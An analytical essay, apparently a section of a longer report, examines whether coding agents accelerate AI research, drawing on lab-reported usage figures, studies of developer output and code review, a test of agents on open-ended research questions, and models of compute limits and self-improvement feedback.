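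## Whether better coding agents speed up AI research

Rules about training data can slow AI research only if better coding agents speed it up. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how much their own staff rely on agents, and these figures are rising steeply. Most measure activity, such as running time, spending or lines of code. Outside researchers have studied the results of similar activity in ordinary software development and in two complete AI research projects.

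### What the laboratories report

According to figures OpenAI published in September 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is roughly one agent running day and night for every person at work. Before June, total agent running time was below total human working time. These figures count all running time, including hours agents spend on hopeless approaches.

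The median OpenAI researcher's use of agents would cost more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users would each cost more than $7,000 a day. Over 250 working days, $600 a day is $150,000 a year, though OpenAI presumably pays less to run its own models. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

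Researchers are also running more experiments. The number per active experimenter reached a record in August, in data going back to January 2025. OpenAI points out that its computing power has grown significantly over the same period, which makes the agents' contribution hard to isolate. If a laboratory's computing power grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year and its research staff by a factor of 2.5, each researcher has about a third more computing power and can run about a third more experiments of the same size without agents.

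OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The analysis excludes tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which are probably common in open-ended research. OpenAI also announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI judged this by its own metrics (Fortune, 2026).

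Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. A headline in The Decoder put the share at over 90 per cent. Neither percentage can be converted into a speed-up. If an engineer who would need ten hours to write a program instead spends nine specifying and checking Claude's code, Claude has written all of the code but saved only one hour.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects other figures from Anthropic. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Staff surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, and developers have misjudged their own speed before. Anthropic also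 compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's were better 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI R&D, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The company has not claimed that AI has doubled its overall pace of progress for any sustained period.

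### From more code to finished software

The largest outside study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seemed not to use AI in 2025 or 2026 were probably using it privately. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting completion tools, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

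| Measure of output | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work people still do at each step, such as reviewing pull requests and preparing releases. They also examined four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. More new apps appeared in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any.

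These results probably understate what agents do for a laboratory. A program written for one experiment doesn't need customers or a polished release, and researchers may delete it the next day. The data also leaves out companies' internal software, and Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from downloads and ratings. But after the code is written, somebody still has to decide which of the new experiments deserve computing power and whether to believe the results.

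He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied those later steps inside one company. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests within twelve months. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and controlled for company-wide trends by comparison with colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

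The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI accounted for a 1.46-fold increase in the main estimate. Most of that gain came from accumulated use, with a modest jump when developers first adopted a tool. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues argue that these methods miss gains that grow with use. Developers chose when to adopt AI, so the exact size of the effect remains uncertain.

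The company kept its new speed partly by checking less, because reviewers could not keep up. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share with an automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent.

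The share of changes that developers later undid did not increase, so the company may have been reviewing more than it needed to. But damage could still appear later as incidents or code that is harder to maintain, neither of which He and colleagues measured. An AI laboratory has more reason to worry about missed errors. A faulty web page annoys users and someone fixes it, but a faulty experiment can produce a plausible number that researchers build on for months.

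Other companies have the same problem. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, from The Next Web, reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a survey and interviews in which developers said they felt pressure to review faster than before. One could produce five pull requests a day but was held back by answering reviewers and restarting builds. Another complained that colleagues "want an approval, they don't want a review".

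### How much of research is coding

Faster coding shortens only the part of a project spent on coding, so the remaining work limits the overall speedup (Amdahl's law). If coding takes 40 of a project's 100 hours, an agent that codes ten times as fast cuts the total to 64 hours, which makes the project 1.56 times as fast. Instant coding would make it 1.67 times as fast.

This calculation assumes that the other 60 hours stay the same, but in the GitHub data, extra code was worth less than that. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with an elasticity of substitution, σ. A value of 0 means that a shortage of one input can't be made up at all with more of the other, and higher values mean that it can to some extent. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next step. In a standard formula for combining two inputs, if coding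 has a weight f and becomes s times as productive, total output rises by a factor of

[ (1 − f) + f · s^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ at 0.5, this is exactly Amdahl's law. With σ at 0.25, a tenfold gain in coding at a weight of 40 per cent raises output only 1.19 times, and an unlimited gain raises it barely more. Nobody has estimated σ for research inside an AI laboratory, where it could be higher or lower. If it is close to the GitHub figure, the 1.56 given by Amdahl's law is optimistic.

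People who expect faster progress can reply that 40 per cent is too low, because agents are taking over more than coding. The table shows how much a higher share would matter under Amdahl's law.

| Share of research time that agents can speed up | Research speed if that part is ten times as fast | Research speed if that part is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.56 times | 1.67 times |
| 60% | 2.17 times | 2.5 times |
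| 80% | 3.57 times | 5 times |

OpenAI's records support the reply. In January 2026 its researchers used agents mainly to write research and infrastructure code. By August they were using them more for every category of work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs. OpenAI also has evidence that this saves people's time. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them. Fewer people post in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the traffic.

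But OpenAI measured the mix of work in tokens, which are a poor guide to hours. An agent can produce a lot of text while watching a training run that a person would have checked twice a day. Agents also need more human steering on harder tasks, so they are unlikely to make every kind of work ten times as fast. Suppose that running and analysing experiments takes 30 hours of the 100-hour project, and agents only double the speed of that part. The project then takes 49 hours instead of 64, which makes research 2.04 times as fast as it was without agents. The 30 hours spent deciding what to do, designing it and discussing it now make up 61 per cent of the project. OpenAI reports that high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what its agents write.

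The bottleneck view therefore weakens as agents start to run and analyse experiments, but any speedup then depends more on how well they can judge research.

### What agents did with a whole research question

Most tests of AI at AI research use tasks that a program can score, and agents do well on many of them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent system cards show models beating people who had 8 to 40 hours to optimise something, but often failing at complex debugging. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on the part of research that has no such score. They gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote each paper then reviewed what the agent wrote.

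One question was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data fed to a certain kind of prediction model has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, access to GPUs and the open web, and several AI tools that could review its drafts.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Of the 11 collaborators who had answered a survey question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

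The papers were bad, and the reviewers gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Both reviewers found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways to detect changed data, failed, and concluded that no such method could exist. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

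The agents also made poor use of criticism. In fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could serve as a reward for training better research agents. However, both papers deserved rejection, so it is unclear whether this reviewer can recognise good work or simply rejects everything.

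Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in OpenAI's Codex software. That agent spent its entire budget in just over two days and failed in most of the same ways, though it found more realistic data. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

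Newer models may already do better. The result also may not matter much if progress at AI companies comes mostly from well-defined improvements, such as making a training program faster, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of it does. But an agent can do all the engineering in a project and still contribute almost nothing to answering the research question. The experiment distinguishes these two abilities, but the laboratories' figures don't, so all of such an agent's running time would count towards a figure like OpenAI's 3.1 workdays.

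### Chips for experiments and for agents

Even agents with excellent judgement would need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its R&D computing power for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. If agents propose twice as many experiments and a laboratory has the same number of chips, it has to make the experiments smaller or leave half of them waiting.

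On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, which provided some unplanned evidence that its researchers could use more GPUs than they have. In the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to training Astra-class models with reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 per cent. But researchers assigned more GPUs to other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. OpenAI reports that researchers found other uses for the computing power almost immediately. This suggests that experiments were already waiting for GPUs, though those experiments may have had little value.

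Coding agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it was at most 1 per cent at the start. OpenAI has not published the current share, but it must believe the agents are worth the computing power they take from experiments.

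How far clever work can replace experiments is unknown. According to Cunningham and colleagues, one attempt to estimate this from changes in wages and computing prices was inconclusive. They also describe a case in which better algorithms stop helping unless training runs grow too. Let A be the quality of a laboratory's algorithms and T the computing power used for training, and suppose that a model's capability is

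C = min(A, T) · T

If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles C from 50 to 100, but improving it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. The formula is deliberately extreme, but other research they cite found a less dramatic effect, with past improvements in algorithms helping large training runs more than small ones.

Some of the work that agents do best also has a limit. If a program already uses a chip at half of its maximum speed, optimisation can at most double the program's speed. Agents could therefore improve such programs quickly at first, then more slowly once they have made the easy gains.

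### Whether gains feed on themselves

A one-off speed-up of research differs from continuing acceleration, which depends on how much each improvement in the models helps researchers find the next one.

To illustrate feedback, suppose coding agents bring an improvement worth 10 units, and each round of improvement leads to another that is 30 per cent as large. The rounds are worth 10, 3, 0.9, 0.27 and so on, for a total of 10 / (1 − 0.3), or about 14.3 units, which is 1.43 times the first gain. If each round were as large as the last, every round would add another 10 units and the total would keep growing. Above 100 per cent, each round would add more than the one before.

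Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out which side of 100 per cent AI research is on. With computing power held fixed, the share that comes back is

L = r · e · k

The first term, r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The researchers assume that both roughly triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. The second term, k, measures how much more capable models become as algorithms improve. The researchers measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate k at about 6.5, so each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The third term, e, is the proportional rise in research effort from each extra point. For L to exceed 1, e must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point.

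To estimate e, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made engineers no faster, and took Anthropic's self-reported fourfold gain as an upper limit for recent models. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, whereas 15 per cent per point would have produced a gain of more than ninefold. They conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

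With these values L is about 0.56, but other plausible assumptions change it greatly. The table shows L under some of them, calculated with the same formula.

| Assumption | Share of each gain that returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Values used by Cunningham and colleagues | 56% | Gains add up to 2.3 times the first |
| The fourfold gain applies only to coding, which takes 40% of research time | 14% | Gains add up to 1.2 times the first |
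| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 113% | Progress accelerates |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 118% | Progress accelerates |

The second row is probably more realistic than the first, because the surveyed engineers were estimating their own productivity, not the laboratory's pace. The third row matters because an average over about 16 months hides any recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. The tenfold figure in the last row is Anson Ho's best guess for all software progress. His range runs from twofold to fiftyfold, which would move the returning share from 36 to about 200 per cent. But the hundredfold rise in OpenAI's use of coding agents suggests that research effort now grows much faster than threefold a year. Without an equally large jump in algorithmic progress, that would lower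 both r and the returning share.

The calculation therefore neither rules out acceleration nor gives good reason to think it has begun. It does show which numbers are missing. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running agents for research, how quickly their algorithms improve, and what share of technical advances AI produced. OpenAI's count of agent-workdays isn't a substitute for any of these.

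### Tracing a gain back to users

None of these figures connects a research gain to training on deployment experience. OpenAI and Anthropic report what their agents do but not how much of the agents' skill came from training on users' sessions, and neither has documented training on its own researchers' sessions.

OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest to showing the full loop, because it describes a coding agent speeding up research that produced another model. The company announced in July 2026 that Sol had helped with the last stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. However, this is a company's claim about its own product, and Kirgis and colleagues note that it does not appear in the 81-page system card. OpenAI also did not say whether learning from users had made Sol any better at this work.

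To test whether training a coding agent on real sessions speeds up AI research, a laboratory would have to compare two copies of the agent on whole research projects, one trained with real sessions and the other trained for just as long without them. It would assign the projects to the copies at random, without telling researchers which copy they had, and give every project the same number of chips. It would record how people spent their time, one of the measures that Chan and colleagues recommend companies track. Finally, it would measure something that affects the development of the next model, such as how much less computing power the laboratory needs to train a model of a given ability.

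Even if training on use works well, its effect on research speed could be too small to measure. If coding takes 40 per cent of research time without an agent, making an agent that already codes ten times as fast as a person another 20 per cent faster speeds up research by only about 1 per cent. If project times typically vary by around 50 per cent, detecting a 1 per cent difference with 80 per cent reliability would take about 36,000 projects for each copy of the agent, more than any laboratory could run. Detecting the 1.56-times speed-up from having the agent at all would take only about 20 projects with it and 20 without.

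A laboratory would do better to measure the steps separately. It could test the two copies on thousands of short research-engineering tasks to see what real sessions add, and run a small trial with and without agents to see how much coding speed matters to finished research. Multiplying the two results would give an estimate of the whole effect. This assumes that a gain on short tasks carries over to long projects, which the two NeurIPS projects make doubtful. The estimate would also miss any benefit that appears only when an agent works with the same researcher for weeks.

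Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper substitutes, such as asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would at least indicate whether researchers or computing power limits progress more. But managers can't know how much of an agent's ability came from customers' use, so only a company with both users' sessions and a research laboratory can compare the two copies. SpaceX has had both since it bought Cursor.
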